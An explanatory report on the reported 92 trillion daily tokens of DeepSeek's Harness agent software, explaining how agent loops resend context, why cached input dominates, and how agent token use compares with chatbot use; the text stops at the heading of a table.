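# DeepSeek Harness's use of 92 trillion tokens a day in November 2026

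## What DeepSeek reported and what the number counts

In November 2026 DeepSeek, an AI company based in Hangzhou, China, said that DeepSeek Harness, its free software for running AI agents, had 1.54 million daily users, who together used about 92 trillion tokens a day. A token is the unit of text that a language model reads or writes, usually a word or part of a word. That averages roughly 60 million tokens per user per day, or about 45 million English words at the common estimate of three words to four tokens, which is far more than anyone could type or read. Nearly all of it is text that passes between the software and the model while the agent works, and the software often sends the model the same text many times.

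At 92 trillion tokens a day, Harness would use about 644 trillion in a week. That is about three times the total for OpenRouter, which passes requests on to models from many companies. OpenRouter handled 210 trillion tokens in the week of 2 to 8 November, according to *DeepSeek Harness reports over 1.5 million daily active users* (Zhang, 2026).

### Tokens, model calls and agents

A program sends a language model some text, and the model produces a reply. Each such exchange is a model call. The text sent is the context, and it includes everything the model has to work with: standing instructions, earlier messages, files and search results. The tokens in the context are the call's input tokens, and the tokens in the reply are its output tokens. A model keeps no memory between calls, so whatever it needs has to be in the context each time.

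An agent is a model that works through a task by repeatedly calling tools, which are ordinary programs that open a file, search the web or run a command. It does this with little human input, whereas in a chatbot a person writes every message and reads every reply. The model only produces text, so other software, called the harness, runs the tools, keeps the context and sends the next call. On the product's launch page, DeepSeek calls the model "the soul of an agent" and describes the harness as the part that lets the agent use tools and keep working in real settings.

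Suppose a user types "Fix the failing date test" and the agent needs three model calls. The token counts below are invented round numbers.

| Call | New in the context | Input tokens | Output tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Standing instructions, descriptions of the tools, the user's request | 10,000 | 100 (a command to open the file) |
| 2 | The first reply and the text of the file | 13,100 | 200 (a correction to the code) |
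| 3 | The second reply and the result of running the test | 13,800 | 100 (a message that the test now passes) |
| Total | | 36,900 | 400 |

The user wrote five words and got a sentence or two back, but the total is 37,300 tokens. The first 10,000 tokens went to the model three times, so they count three times. Output makes up about 1 percent of the total.

The last term, "official API", refers to DeepSeek's own paid service through which software, including Harness, sends requests to DeepSeek's models. An API, or application programming interface, lets one program send requests to another. DeepSeek can count the tokens because it meters this traffic in order to charge for it.

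### The product

DeepSeek released version 0.1 of Harness on 13 August 2026 as a preview for developers. It published the source code under the MIT license, which lets anyone use and alter the software, and the project collected 33,000 stars (public bookmarks) on the code-sharing site GitHub within hours, according to i-SCOOP's *DeepSeek Harness turns every part of an agent runtime into a swappable*. Users had to start this version from a command line. Version 0.2 followed on 29 September with installers for Mac and Windows, according to 智东西's *刚刚，DeepSeek Harness桌面端上线，梁文锋开送Token了* (2026).

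The desktop version widened the audience. *DeepSeek Harness桌面版实测* (2026), a hands-on review by the Chinese technology outlet 爱范儿, notes that DeepSeek's own introduction now led with office work instead of programming. The examples were sorting the material in a Word file, analyzing a spreadsheet and drawing charts from it, pulling information out of a PDF, and turning the result into slides. So the 92 trillion tokens cover a good deal besides code, though DeepSeek has given no breakdown by type of work.

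Harness's design principle is that "everything is a plugin". A plugin is a component that a user can add, remove or replace without changing the rest of the program. Harness's plugins include the tools, the storage, the scheduling, the user interface, the connection to the model and the loop that sends one call after another. Harness also logs everything the model receives, so a user can later check what went into the context and where it came from.

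Some of these components directly affect the token count. 机器之心's *DeepSeek Harness出桌面版了！* found two plug-ins for using multiple agents in a build of the desktop version that circulated before the official release. One lets an agent hand parts of a job to sub-agents, each of which makes its own model calls. The other, which is experimental, lets teams of agents share a task board. Version 0.2 also added automated tasks, which can run on a schedule. One person can therefore run several agents at once and use tokens while away from the computer.

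The software is free, but users pay for model calls. In the desktop version, they either enter an API key (a code that identifies a paying account) or log in with an account on DeepSeek's developer platform and spend the balance there. 爱范儿's reviewer found that logging in did not import conversations from DeepSeek's chatbot app. The app is a separate product, and the Harness figures don't include people who use only the app.

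### The statement of 5 November

The Harness team published its numbers on the evening of 5 November, and 刘 (2026) reported them that night for the Chinese business outlet Yicai in *DeepSeek Harness 官宣日活达154万，日消耗92 万亿Token*. The next morning, 杨 (2026) used almost the same words in *DeepSeek Harness* for the technology site DoNews, so the wording is presumably DeepSeek's own. Roughly translated, it is that as of 4 November, counting users of the official API, DeepSeek Harness had reached 1.54 million daily active users and was consuming about 92 trillion tokens a day. 凤凰网's *DeepSeek Harness日活达154万，第三方插件增至3.5万个* (2026) states explicitly that both numbers cover only the official API.

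DeepSeek repeated the figures in English on X on Sunday 8 November, and most coverage outside China dates from then. Bloomberg's *DeepSeek’s AI Agent Platform Hits 1.54 Million Daily Users* (2026) stated the same restriction more plainly, describing the user count as the number of users connecting to DeepSeek's own servers.

DeepSeek also said in the statement that outside developers had made about 35,000 plug-ins and that about 60 percent of active users had built or installed at least one. 凤凰网's *DeepSeek Harness日活154万、日均92万亿token，要靠插件生态叫板硅谷* (2026) reported instead that 60 percent of users had built a plug-in themselves, a much stronger claim than DeepSeek made.

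DeepSeek reported user counts for three dates: 271,000 on 30 September, 429,000 on 7 October and 1.54 million on 4 November. The count rose by 58 percent in the first week and multiplied by 3.6 over the next four weeks.

Reports disagree about the period each figure covers. Yicai Global's *DeepSeek Harness Releases DAU Data for First Time, Topping 1.5 Million* presents all three figures as averages over the week ending on the date given. 钛媒体's *DeepSeek Harness首次披露*, a brief from the outlet known in English as TMTPost, labels the September figure a seven-day average but treats the November figure as the count for 4 November alone. Yicai Global's reading is more likely. All three dates are Wednesdays, which fits a series of weekly averages, and it would be odd for a company to begin a series with an average and end it with one day's count. 钛媒体 also assigns the 92 trillion tokens to 4 November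 alone, while Yicai Global gives that number as users' daily consumption without naming a period.

If the user figures are weekly averages, the early ones are an unreliable base for calculating a growth rate, which matters for any projection of how much computing capacity DeepSeek will need. The desktop version was available for only two days of the week that ended on 30 September, so the 271,000 users that week were mostly using the older command-line product. The following week coincided with China's National Day holiday, when fewer people do office work, but it also fell within a promotion in which DeepSeek gave eligible users 6 yuan of credit for logging in to the desktop version. These effects push the figures in different directions, and nobody outside DeepSeek can separate them.

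### Sixty million tokens per user

DeepSeek's statement, as reported, gives the two totals and leaves the division to the reader. Zhang, writing for the Chinese state-owned newspaper Global Times, did the sum and arrived at roughly 60 million:

92,000,000,000,000 tokens ÷ 1,540,000 users ≈ 59.7 million tokens per user per day

That is about 690 tokens a second, averaged over the whole day. Rounding in the published figures makes little difference. If "about 92 trillion" means anything between 91.5 and 92.5 trillion, the result is still between 59 and 61 million tokens a day.

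A mismatch in dates would matter more. If the 1.54 million is a weekly average but the 92 trillion is the total for 4 November alone, the number of users that day would be about 14 percent above the weekly average, assuming the week ended on 4 November and growth continued at the rate seen since 7 October. About 1.76 million users would then have used an average of about 52 million tokens each. The figure of 60 million is best read as "50 to 60 million", and the difference is unimportant for most purposes.

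A bigger source of doubt is that DeepSeek did not define an active "user". Accounts are the easiest thing to count through an API. If several colleagues shared one account, or a company ran an automated job under a single key, the tokens per "user" would rise without any one person using more. People with two accounts would lower the figure, though probably by less.

### Who falls outside the count

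Harness connects to models through a plug-in, so it can run models from DeepSeek's competitors. Amplifying's *DeepSeek Harness*, an entry in an index of coding agents, lists Anthropic, OpenAI and the Chinese companies Moonshot AI and Z.ai among the supported providers, along with any custom service that follows the OpenAI or Anthropic format. The provider the user chooses bills them directly. A programmer who uses Harness every day but only with Anthropic's Claude is not counted in either the 1.54 million or the 92 trillion.

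The number of such users is unknown. The 92 trillion tokens cover only the use of DeepSeek's harness with DeepSeek's paid service. Total use of Harness must be somewhat higher. DeepSeek's total as a company must also be higher, since its chatbot app and the other programs that use its API add traffic.

Outsiders have little to check the numbers against. Amplifying notes that nobody has independently audited them and that Harness leaves no mark on users' published code, so Amplifying's index can't measure their output. Amplifying counts about 827,000 weekly downloads of the command-line version from npm, a public library of software packages. That shows wide interest, but it excludes everyone who used the desktop installer, and a single developer or automated system can download a package many times. The download count therefore can't confirm or rule out the reported 1.54 million daily users.

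### What the total leaves out

DeepSeek did not say how the 92 trillion tokens divide between input and output. The best clue is its September estimate of what the 6 yuan credit would buy in typical agent work. 智东西 reported the estimate as about 120 million tokens of cached input, 1.48 million of new input and 0.52 million of output. Cached input is text that the model processed in an earlier call and for which DeepSeek has stored the results; new input is text that the model still has to process. Output is less than half a percent of this total, an even smaller share than in the invented example of the date test.

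DeepSeek also didn't say whether the 92 trillion tokens include cached input, but they almost certainly do. In the September mix, only one token in 61 was new input or output. If the 60 million tokens per user per day were all new input and output, total traffic including cached input would be more than 3.6 billion tokens per user per day, or about 42,000 per second. That average isn't credible for 1.54 million people, many of whom had only just started using the product. Most of the 92 trillion tokens were therefore almost certainly cached input, which takes far less computation to process than new input or output.

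It is also unclear which models processed the tokens, and larger models generally need more computing per token. V4-Pro, which i-SCOOP describes as the company's flagship for agents, became generally available on the same day as Harness. But the picture of the app on DeepSeek's current product page shows V4.1 Flash selected, and DeepSeek also used V4.1 Flash pricing in its September estimate. This suggests that Flash handles much of the traffic, but the evidence is thin, and DeepSeek has not published each model's share of the tokens.

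The largest gap concerns how use is spread among users. Sixty million tokens is a mean, which describes the typical user only when most people are fairly close to it, and Harness users probably are not. Someone who installs the program, asks one question and closes it counts as a daily user, and so does someone with a team of agents rewriting a large program overnight. The daily count was only 271,000 at the end of September, so at least four in five of the users on an average day in early November were not using Harness on an average day five weeks before. Many were probably still trying it out.

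The mean can be far from typical use. If, hypothetically, a tenth of the users accounted for nine-tenths of the tokens, those 154,000 heavy users would average about 540 million tokens a day each, and the other 1.39 million would average under 7 million. The mean would still be 60 million, though hardly anyone would be near it. DeepSeek could show whether the mean reflects typical use by publishing the median (the amount that half of users exceed) or the share of tokens used by the heaviest users.

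## How one agent task uses millions of tokens

The invented date-test example took three model calls and used 37,300 tokens. Real tasks often take dozens of calls, and the total number of tokens rises much faster than the number of calls.

### The agent loop

Agents that write code, analyze data or do office work mostly run in the same loop:

1. The harness puts together a context from its standing instructions, the descriptions of its tools and the user's request, and sends it to the model.
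2. The model replies. If it needs something, its reply includes a tool request, a short piece of structured text that names a tool and gives the details, such as which file to open.
3. The harness runs the tool and gets a result, such as the text of the file, a list of search hits or an error message.
4. The harness adds the reply and the result to the end of the context and sends the whole context again.
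5. The loop continues until the model writes a reply without a tool request. The harness shows that reply to the user.

Most of the tokens come from step 4. A test result that the model needs only on the fifth call is sent again with the sixth call and every later one. So are the descriptions of tools that the agent never uses. *From LLM Inference to Agentic Workloads* (Chang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) calls the tokens used for tool descriptions, raw tool results and safety checks a "control-plane tax", and found that it grows over a long session.

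*TraceLab* (Zhu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) recorded 357,161 model calls from the daily work of 43 developers over about eight months. The developers used Claude Code and Codex, the coding agents of Anthropic and OpenAI. The agents made an average of 8.8 calls per user request and 84 per session. A follow-up request starts with the context left by earlier requests in the same session, so the token count depends on the number of calls in the whole session.

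### Why the total grows with the square of the number of calls

Suppose the first call has a context of c tokens, and each further call adds d tokens, consisting of the model's last reply and the tool's result. The inputs of N calls are then:

c, c + d, c + 2d, …, c + (N − 1)d

The starting context appears in all N calls, which gives N·c. The additions come to d × (0 + 1 + 2 + … + (N − 1)), and the whole numbers from 0 to N − 1 add up to N(N − 1)/2. Therefore:

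total input = N·c + d·N(N − 1)/2

When N is large, N(N − 1)/2 is close to N²/2, so the second term grows with the square of the number of calls. A task that runs twice as long has twice as many calls, and the average call also carries nearly twice as much text.

Take a starting context of 20,000 tokens, 2,000 more per call, and 100 calls:

100 × 20,000 + 2,000 × (100 × 99)/2 = 2,000,000 + 9,900,000 = 11,900,000

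The last call contains every input token once, for a total of 20,000 + 99 × 2,000 = 218,000 tokens. The harness sent each of these about 55 times on average, which adds up to the 11.9 million input tokens. Most of the repeats would be cached input.

| Calls | Distinct input tokens | Total input tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 38,000 | 290,000 |
| 50 | 118,000 | 3.45 million |
| 100 | 218,000 | 11.9 million |
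| 200 | 418,000 | 43.8 million |

These values of c and d are realistic for coding. When the context grew from one call to the next, Zhu and colleagues found an average increase of 1,719 tokens in Claude Code and 1,838 in Codex. The starting context can be checked only roughly. *Token Reduction Is Not Cost Reduction* (Weinberger and Hozez, 2026) reports that standing instructions and tool descriptions made up 71.6 percent of the context in 1,212 Claude Code sessions, which averaged about ten calls each. In the formula, the starting context makes up a similar share of the input at ten calls, 69 percent.

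That share falls as a task goes on. With these values, the two terms are equal at 21 calls, and after that the accumulated replies and results are the larger term. *Proof of Time* (2026), a benchmark of scientific judgment, offers some direct evidence that token use grows faster than the number of calls. It raised an agent's message limit from 15 to 30 and then 50, and token use often rose by a larger proportion than the limit did.

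### From one task to 60 million tokens a day

Five of these 100-call tasks use 59.5 million tokens, almost exactly the average for a Harness user. The match is weak evidence, since other plausible values would give quite different totals. But V4.1 Flash, the model that seems to handle much of Harness's traffic, used a similar number of tokens per task in *RobotWorld* (2026), a benchmark in which agents operate robots. It used 907 million tokens on 84 tasks, or about 10.8 million each, including cached input and output. The loop is similar to the one in office work, though the tasks differ.

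DeepSeek's own data allow another check. V4.1 Flash calls had an average input of 98,440 tokens, according to 凤凰网's *DeepSeek开源昇腾推理代码* (2026):

60,000,000 ÷ 98,440 ≈ 610

Sixty million tokens per user per day is about 600 calls. The formula gives an average input of 98,000 tokens per call for a task of about 80 calls, so 600 calls would be seven or eight such tasks.

The average comes from figures DeepSeek reported on 1 December for all V4.1 Flash traffic on one type of Huawei machine, so it isn't specific to Harness or to early November. If short calls from other software lowered the average, Harness users made fewer and longer calls than estimated here.

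Six hundred calls is a lot for an average user. In the sessions that Zhu and colleagues recorded, each call averaged about 28 seconds, including the time the tools needed, so 600 calls would keep one agent busy for 4.7 hours. A faster model would need less time. The 43 developers in that study sent 54.9 billion input tokens, which is only about 5 million per person per calendar day. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because DeepSeek's average counts only people who used Harness on a given day, and the developers didn't all use their agents daily. Still, DeepSeek's average is more than ten times as high, most likely because a minority of Harness users run several agents at once or leave them working for hours.

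### A data-analysis task in the same loop

Suppose a manager asks which of April's discount offers paid for themselves. The agent first lists the company's database tables, then the columns of those that look relevant. It writes a query and gets rows back. It loads the result into a Python program, which stops with an error message, so the agent corrects the program and runs it again. Then it draws a chart and writes a summary. The table descriptions, the rows, the error message and both versions of the program all stay in the context until the end.

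The chart can also go into the context, because V4.1 Flash accepts images. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), DeepSeek's technical report on the model, describes it using screen captures to inspect and correct its own work. Each image the model views takes up tokens in the context.

Data analysis differs from coding mainly in that most of the data never reaches the model. A coding agent generally has to read the code it changes, but a data agent can run a program over a billion rows and read only the answer. *Argo-Bench* (Tomitsuka, Raayatsanati et al., 2026) tested agents on 210 tasks at a simulated food-delivery company with 235 tables and 7.5 billion rows. Its query tool shows the model the first 50 rows of a result and saves the rest, up to a million rows, in a file the agent can open from Python.

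Descriptions of the data can still use many tokens. In *Agentic NL2SQL to Reduce Computational Costs* (2025), an agent that looked up only the tables it needed used 4,264 tokens per task on a collection of 319 tables, while a simpler method used 34,602. The gap was much smaller with 42 tables, where the agent used 3,670 tokens and the simpler method used 7,407.

Errors are also harder to notice. A coding agent can usually run tests to see whether a change works, but a query with the wrong definition runs normally and returns a wrong number. A careful data agent therefore makes extra calls to check its work. One *Argo-Bench* task resembles the manager's question and requires separate results for members and non-members. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol first identified members by their contract dates. It checked one day's orders and found 1,057 from supposed members who had received no member benefit.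 Its second definition produced 903 errors in the other direction, and its third left seven. It got the right answer, as did only two of the other 46 combinations of model and reasoning setting.

V4.1 Flash averaged 125 calls per task on *Argo-Bench*. If its context grew as in the coding example, each task would use about 18 million input tokens.

### What studies have measured

*How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (Bai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed study of token use in coding. Eight models each tried 500 real problems from open-source software projects, four times per problem, in the same harness. Input made up most of the tokens and most of the cost.

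Token use varied even when a model repeated the same task. Of a model's four runs on a problem, the one that used the most tokens typically used about twice as many as the one that used the fewest, and in extreme cases 30 times as many. Models also differed from one another, with Kimi-K2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each using over 1.5 million more tokens on average than GPT-5 on the same problems.

Experts' estimates of a problem's difficulty only weakly predicted how many tokens it would use. About 7 percent of the problems they expected to take under 15 minutes used more tokens than the average problem rated at over an hour. The models' forecasts of their own token use were generally too low, and their correlation with actual use never exceeded 0.39.

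Benchmarks like this one probably understate daily use, because each problem is independent of the others. *The Storage View Of KV Cache* (2026) reports one set of runs on such problems that averaged 46.8 calls per session and about 22,000 input tokens per call, or roughly 1 million tokens per session. The sessions that Zhu and colleagues recorded averaged 12.9 million tokens, but a few very long sessions raised that average considerably, and the median session had only about 16 calls. *The Storage View Of KV Cache* also includes two hours of live commercial traffic from coding agents, which was lighter still, at 1.6 calls per session and 5,700 input tokens per call.

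Token use varies even more between people than between runs. In *The AI Era's Lines of Code?*, Agarwal, Lvova and colleagues (2026) followed 404 engineers at the software company JetBrains for five weeks. An engineer at the 90th percentile used 71 times as many tokens as one at the 10th, and the heaviest third of users accounted for 79 percent of the total. Token use may be just as uneven among Harness users.

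Fewer measurements exist for data analysis, and they vary widely. *DS-STAR* (2025) compared data-science agents on ten tasks, using Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. A basic agent called ReAct used about 45,000 input tokens per task, and the more elaborate DS-STAR used about 155,000. In *TreasuryQA Bench* (2026), agents answered questions from an archive of scanned financial records, and three leading models used between 2.5 and 4.2 million input tokens per attempt.

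| Source | Agent or model | Input tokens | Output tokens | Input per output token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *DS-STAR* | ReAct, per task | 45,000 | 2,900 | 15 |
| *DS-STAR* | DS-STAR, per task | 155,000 | 3,400 | 46 |
| *TreasuryQA Bench* | Gemini 4 Argon, per attempt | 4.2 million | 34,400 | 123 |
| *TreasuryQA Bench* | Claude Opus 5.5, per attempt | 2.5 million | 16,100 | 153 |
| *TreasuryQA Bench* | GPT-6.1 Sol, per attempt | 2.8 million | 6,000 | 467 |
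| Zhu and colleagues | Claude Code and Codex, per session | 12.9 million | 43,800 | 294 |

The ratio of input to output tokens tends to be higher in longer tasks, because the harness keeps resending old input while the model writes each reply only once. Agarwal and colleagues found that the median call at JetBrains sent about 400 times as many tokens as it received. DeepSeek's September estimate for typical agent work is about 234 input tokens per output token, well within the range for long tasks.

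### What raises the total

Agents tend to use more tokens when they fail, because they often keep trying and every new attempt resends the record of the old ones. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) examined how coding agents repaired bugs that need changes in several places. Failed repairs used 32.5 percent more input tokens than successful ones with Codex, 44.1 percent more with Qwen Code and 440 percent more with Gemini CLI. Technical faults can also increase token use. In one data-analysis run in *Semantic Atoms for Scalable Text Analysis in Data Analytics* (2026), temporary failures at the model provider turned 33 planned calls into 105 requests.

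Many models write out intermediate reasoning before they answer. This adds little directly, because the reasoning counts as output, which is a tiny part of the total. The effect is larger if the harness keeps the reasoning in the context. An extra 500 tokens per call would then raise the 100-call example from 11.9 million to 14.4 million tokens.

Parallel agents multiply the total when they take on more work, but splitting a fixed amount of work among them can reduce it. Four sub-agents that each start with 20,000 tokens of context and make 25 calls use 4.4 million tokens in total, while one agent that makes all 100 calls uses 11.9 million. In practice the reduction is smaller, because sub-agents often read the same files and the main agent has to read their reports.

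Unattended runs probably matter most, since nobody is there to stop them. In the example, a task would reach V4.1 Flash's context limit of one million tokens after about 490 calls. By then it would have used about 250 million tokens in total, as much as four average Harness users use in a day.

DeepSeek is designing for more of this kind of use. In a 31 October article summarized by Yicai Global, the Harness team argued that human attention limits how many tasks today's agents can handle. It proposed a "super-agent" that keeps its context between sessions and works on several complex tasks at once. The number of users who already work in a similar way is unknown.

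### What lowers the total

The most common way to shorten a long context is to summarize it. When the context nears the model's limit, the harness has a model write a short summary and continues from that. Suppose the harness does this after 50 calls of the 100-call example and replaces everything but the starting context with a 5,000-token summary. The total, including the call that writes the summary, falls from 11.9 million to about 7.3 million tokens. However, the summary may leave out something the agent needs later.

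Zhu and colleagues detected summarizing in 9.7 percent of sessions, which is less often than the length of the contexts might suggest. The rate was 18.4 percent in Codex and 4.5 percent in Claude Code, which fits Codex's shorter context limit.

A cruder method is to hide old tool results and keep the rest. *The Complexity Trap* (2025) found this was the cheapest option in four of five setups, partly because it needs no extra call to write a summary. In three of the setups, it cut the cost per task by 10, 51 and 56 percent. The share of problems solved fell by 12 percent in one of those three and rose by 7 and 8.5 percent in the other two.

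An agent can also discard its working memory after each part of a job. The chemistry agent in *El Agente Quntur* (2026) does this after it extracts data from output files. It used 28.3 million tokens on 17 tasks, compared with 110.4 million for Claude Code, although the two systems differ in other ways. In data analysis, organizing the data beforehand reduces token use. *Data Agents* (2026) reports that this cut input tokens per task on complex questions from 178,500 to 27,600, because the agent had to search less for the right tables.

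Shortening tool results can make a task more expensive. Weinberger and Hozez compared several shortening methods in 2,908 runs of Claude Code on 103 coding tasks. The most aggressive method removed 38.4 percent of the tokens in tool results, but the bill rose by 6.8 percent. When the shortened text lacked something the model needed, the agent searched again or ran more tests, and each extra call sent the whole context again.

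By the formula, halving the tokens added per call in the 100-call example cuts the total from 11.9 million to about 7 million. But if the agent then needs 136 calls instead of 100, the total returns to 11.9 million.

Reducing the number of calls avoids that problem. Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) noticed in *TokenEconomizer* that agents repeatedly incur the same costs when they work on one project. Their controller runs outside the agent and uses experience from earlier tasks. It cut the average token cost of three coding agents by 18 to 31 percent, with about the same success rate.

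### Do more tokens bring better results?

To test whether using more tokens improves accuracy, Bai and colleagues compared runs of the same model on the same problem. Comparing different problems would be misleading, because hard problems take more tokens and also fail more often. Accuracy rose a little from the run that used the fewest tokens to the run that used the second fewest, then leveled off. The runs that used the most tokens contained many more repeated views and edits of the same files, which suggests that much of the additional token use went to repeating work without making progress.

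Extra tokens can improve results when they give the model new information. *DS-STAR* gives the model a detailed description of each data file, which is the main reason it used 3.5 times as much input as the basic agent. It got 45 percent of the hard questions right, against 10 percent for the basic agent.

Models that made more calls on *Argo-Bench* did not tend to score higher. GPT-6 Astra averaged 23 calls per task and scored 51.8 out of 100, while Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 averaged 250 calls and scored 20.7. More reasoning helped some models. Tomitsuka and colleagues found that Claude Opus 5.5's score rose from 32.6 at the lowest reasoning setting to 59.5 at the highest, while V4.1 Flash's rose only from 21.6 to 25.4, with a slight dip in between.

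Outside benchmarks, the returns look modest. Agarwal and colleagues report that in weeks when JetBrains engineers used twice their usual number of tokens, they made only about 10 percent more commits (saved changes to the code). Engineers chose how much to use the agents, so this doesn't show what would happen if a company pushed them to use more. Commits also don't measure everything agents do. In 89 percent of survey responses about coding agents, technical staff at the company said they had used the agent that week for something other than writing code, most often for processing and analyzing data.

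## How agent use compares with chatbot use

The ratio of agent to chatbot token use depends on the unit of comparison. Agents on one large platform used about 24 times as many tokens per model call as people did in October 2026. A long agent task uses hundreds of times as many tokens as a chatbot conversation. The average Harness user probably uses around a thousand times as many tokens per day as a chatbot user. Most published ratios are far lower, largely because they describe short tasks.

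### A ten-turn chat

A chatbot also resends the whole conversation with every message, so the formula for agents applies to it too. Suppose the standing instructions and the first question take up 1,000 tokens, each answer is 350 tokens long, and each new question is 50. The input for ten calls is then:

10 × 1,000 + 400 × (10 × 9)/2 = 10,000 + 18,000 = 28,000 tokens

The answers add 3,500 output tokens, for a total of 31,500. The 100-call coding task in the previous section used 11.9 million input tokens, or 425 times as many input tokens as this chat. The task had ten times as many calls, and its average call had about 42 times as much input.

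| | Calls | Starting context | Added per call | Total input | Average input per call |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten-turn chat | 10 | 1,000 | 400 | 28,000 | 2,800 |
| Very long chat | 100 | 1,000 | 400 | 2.08 million | 20,800 |
| Short agent task | 10 | 20,000 | 2,000 | 290,000 | 29,000 |
| Long agent task | 100 | 20,000 | 2,000 | 11.9 million | 119,000 |

Extending the ten-turn chat to 100 turns would multiply its input by 74. An agent that stopped after ten calls would use about ten times as much input as the ten-turn chat, because it starts with longer instructions and reads files instead of short questions. Few people send 100 messages in one conversation, but an agent can make 100 calls while its user is away.

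### Measurements from OpenRouter

The most detailed published measurements are in OpenRouter's *State of AI, 2026* (2026), which covers 3,130 trillion tokens and 209 billion requests from December 2025 through November 2026.

OpenRouter can't see whether a person or an agent sent a request, so it classifies API keys by their behavior. Each month it scores every key on seven signals, such as how often the key's requests use tools and how quickly they follow one another. Keys with high scores count as agentic, those with low scores as human, and the rest as mixed. The labels are imperfect, since a person may be closely supervising a key labeled agentic, and a key labeled human may serve an app with many users.

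| October 2026 | Agentic keys | Human keys |
|---|---|---|
| Average tokens per request | 86,200 | about 3,500 |
| Average turns per conversation | 112 | 6 |
| Requests that use a tool | 80% | 1% |
| Median time between requests | 8.5 seconds | 47 seconds |

The human average is close to the 3,150 tokens per call in the ten-turn example, counting input and output. The agentic average is close to the 98,440 input tokens per call that DeepSeek reported for V4.1 Flash, which suggests that much of that model's traffic also comes from agents.

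If each turn is one request, multiplying the first two rows gives about 9.7 million tokens per conversation for agentic keys and 21,000 for human keys, a ratio of about 460. OpenRouter doesn't publish this ratio, and it would be different if OpenRouter averaged turns over keys instead of conversations. Still, it is close to the 425 in the worked example.

Agents' requests have grown longer. The average agentic request had 11 times as many tokens as the average human one in December 2025 and 24 times as many in October 2026. *State of AI* (2026), an earlier study, analyzed over 100 trillion tokens of OpenRouter's traffic from 2023 to 2025. Programming requests in that study averaged more than 20,000 input tokens, according to a summary by Empirical Economics of AI, a site that collects such research.

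The gap is much smaller without cached input. OpenRouter's *Cache is Crucial* (2026) reports that in September, cached input made up just under 90 percent of agents' tokens and output around 1 percent. For human keys, most tokens were new input and around 12 percent were output. At October's request lengths, these shares imply that the model wrote roughly 900 tokens per agentic request and 400 per human one. An agentic request had roughly 2.5 to 5 times as many tokens of new input and output combined as a human one.

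In the week of 23 November, all agentic keys on OpenRouter together used 8.3 times as many tokens as all human keys together. The ratio was about 7 at the end of September and 5.2 in early August, according to 凤凰网's *AI开始替人类调用AI！token用量已是人类5.2倍* (2026). The ratio compares totals for the whole platform, so it rises when more developers run agents, even if each agent uses no more tokens than before. It doesn't measure how many tokens one agent task uses compared with one chat.

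### Why other published ratios are lower

The best-known comparison of token use by agents and chatbots comes from Anthropic's 2025 article *How we built our multi-agent research system*. Anthropic found that agents typically used about 4 times as many tokens as chats, and multi-agent systems used about 15 times as many as chats.

The tool searched the web, often only briefly. Anthropic's instructions to the lead agent suggested one agent and 3 to 10 tool calls for a simple fact, and two to four sub-agents with 10 to 15 calls each for a direct comparison. With the values used above, a coding agent has used 4 times as much input as the ten-turn chat after about five calls, and 15 times as much after about 13. Anthropic's ratios are therefore plausible for short tasks but a poor guide to an agent that works for hours.

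CGTN, a Chinese state broadcaster, reported in 2026 that coding agents can use 10 to 50 times as many tokens as a standard chat. It gave no source, but the range is reasonable for tasks of about 10 to 30 calls. 凤凰网's August article equated one agent task with a hundred chats, each using a few thousand tokens at most. The total would be a few hundred thousand tokens per task, which again suggests about ten calls.

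People give agents longer jobs than they give chatbots, so these ratios reflect both the amount of work and the way agents do it. None of them comes from observing the same people doing the same work with a chatbot and then with an agent.

### DeepSeek's own traffic in early 2025

DeepSeek's earlier traffic is a useful baseline because the same company counted both. In the 24 hours to noon on 28 February 2025, its V3 and R1 models processed 608 billion input tokens, 342 billion of them cached, and generated 168 billion output tokens. Atlas Cloud's *Cross-Node Expert Parallelism* reproduces these figures from a DeepSeek overview, which DeepSeek's *Open Infra Index* (2025) lists as the last release in a week of technical publications.

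The total was 776 billion tokens, so Harness's 92 trillion is about 119 times as many. The rise looks very different when the tokens are separated by type:

| | All DeepSeek services, February 2025 | Harness, November 2026 (estimate) | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cached input | 342 billion | 90.5 trillion | 265-fold |
| New input | 266 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.2-fold |
| Output | 168 billion | 390 billion | 2.3-fold |
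| Total | 776 billion | 92 trillion | 119-fold |

The Harness column applies the token mix from DeepSeek's September estimate of typical agent work to the 92 trillion tokens. If that mix is right, Harness users received only a little over twice as much text from the models as all of DeepSeek's users did on that day in 2025, and almost all of the increase in total tokens is cached input.

The estimate for new input is the least certain, because a small change in the cached share changes it a lot. In DeepSeek's September estimate, about 98.8 percent of input is cached. OpenRouter measured about 96 percent in September for agents using DeepSeek as a provider through its platform. If Harness's rate were also 96 percent, its new input would be about 3.7 trillion tokens a day, or 14 times the 2025 figure.

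The 2025 data cover DeepSeek's website, app and API, so they don't measure only chatbot use. Some of the API traffic may have come from early agents or from programs that processed documents in bulk. Most exchanges were probably short, though. Each output token had an average context of 4,989 tokens, about a twentieth of the average input of a V4.1 Flash call in late 2026.

### Tokens per chatbot user

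Few companies publish both a token total and a user count for a chatbot. ByteDance, the Chinese company that owns TikTok, comes closest. Its Doubao models processed 180 trillion tokens a day in June 2026, and more than 200 million people a day used the Doubao app, according to 凤凰网's *豆包大模型的日均tokens调用量达到180万亿* (2026). That is about 900,000 tokens per app user per day.

That is an upper limit, and the true average is probably far lower, because the 180 trillion covers all use of the models, including by companies that pay for them through ByteDance's cloud business, Volcano Engine. 凤凰网's *两年增长1500倍，豆包大模型，最新发布* (2026) links the growth to programming, agents and video generation, most of which takes place outside ordinary chats.

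DeepSeek gave no user count with its 2025 total, so an estimate of use per person is rougher. If 10 million people used its services that day, they averaged at most 78,000 tokens each, or at most 26,000 if there were 30 million users. The ten-turn chat above used 31,500 tokens, so these averages would equal one to three such chats a day.

A reasonable range for a chatbot user is therefore 25,000 to 80,000 tokens a day. The Harness average of 60 million is 750 to 2,400 times as many. Even if the Harness average were 50 million and every Doubao token came from the app, the ratio would be about 55.

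The gap is smaller for output alone. If Harness produced 390 billion output tokens a day, each user received about 250,000, or about 70 times the 3,500 in the ten-turn chat. That would come to nearly 190,000 English words a day, so much of this output must be tool requests, code and reasoning that users never look at.

### Other companies' and national totals

The table converts the main published totals to tokens per day. The dates matter, because several of these totals have been doubling within months.

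| | Date | Tokens per day | What the total covers |
|---|---|---|---|
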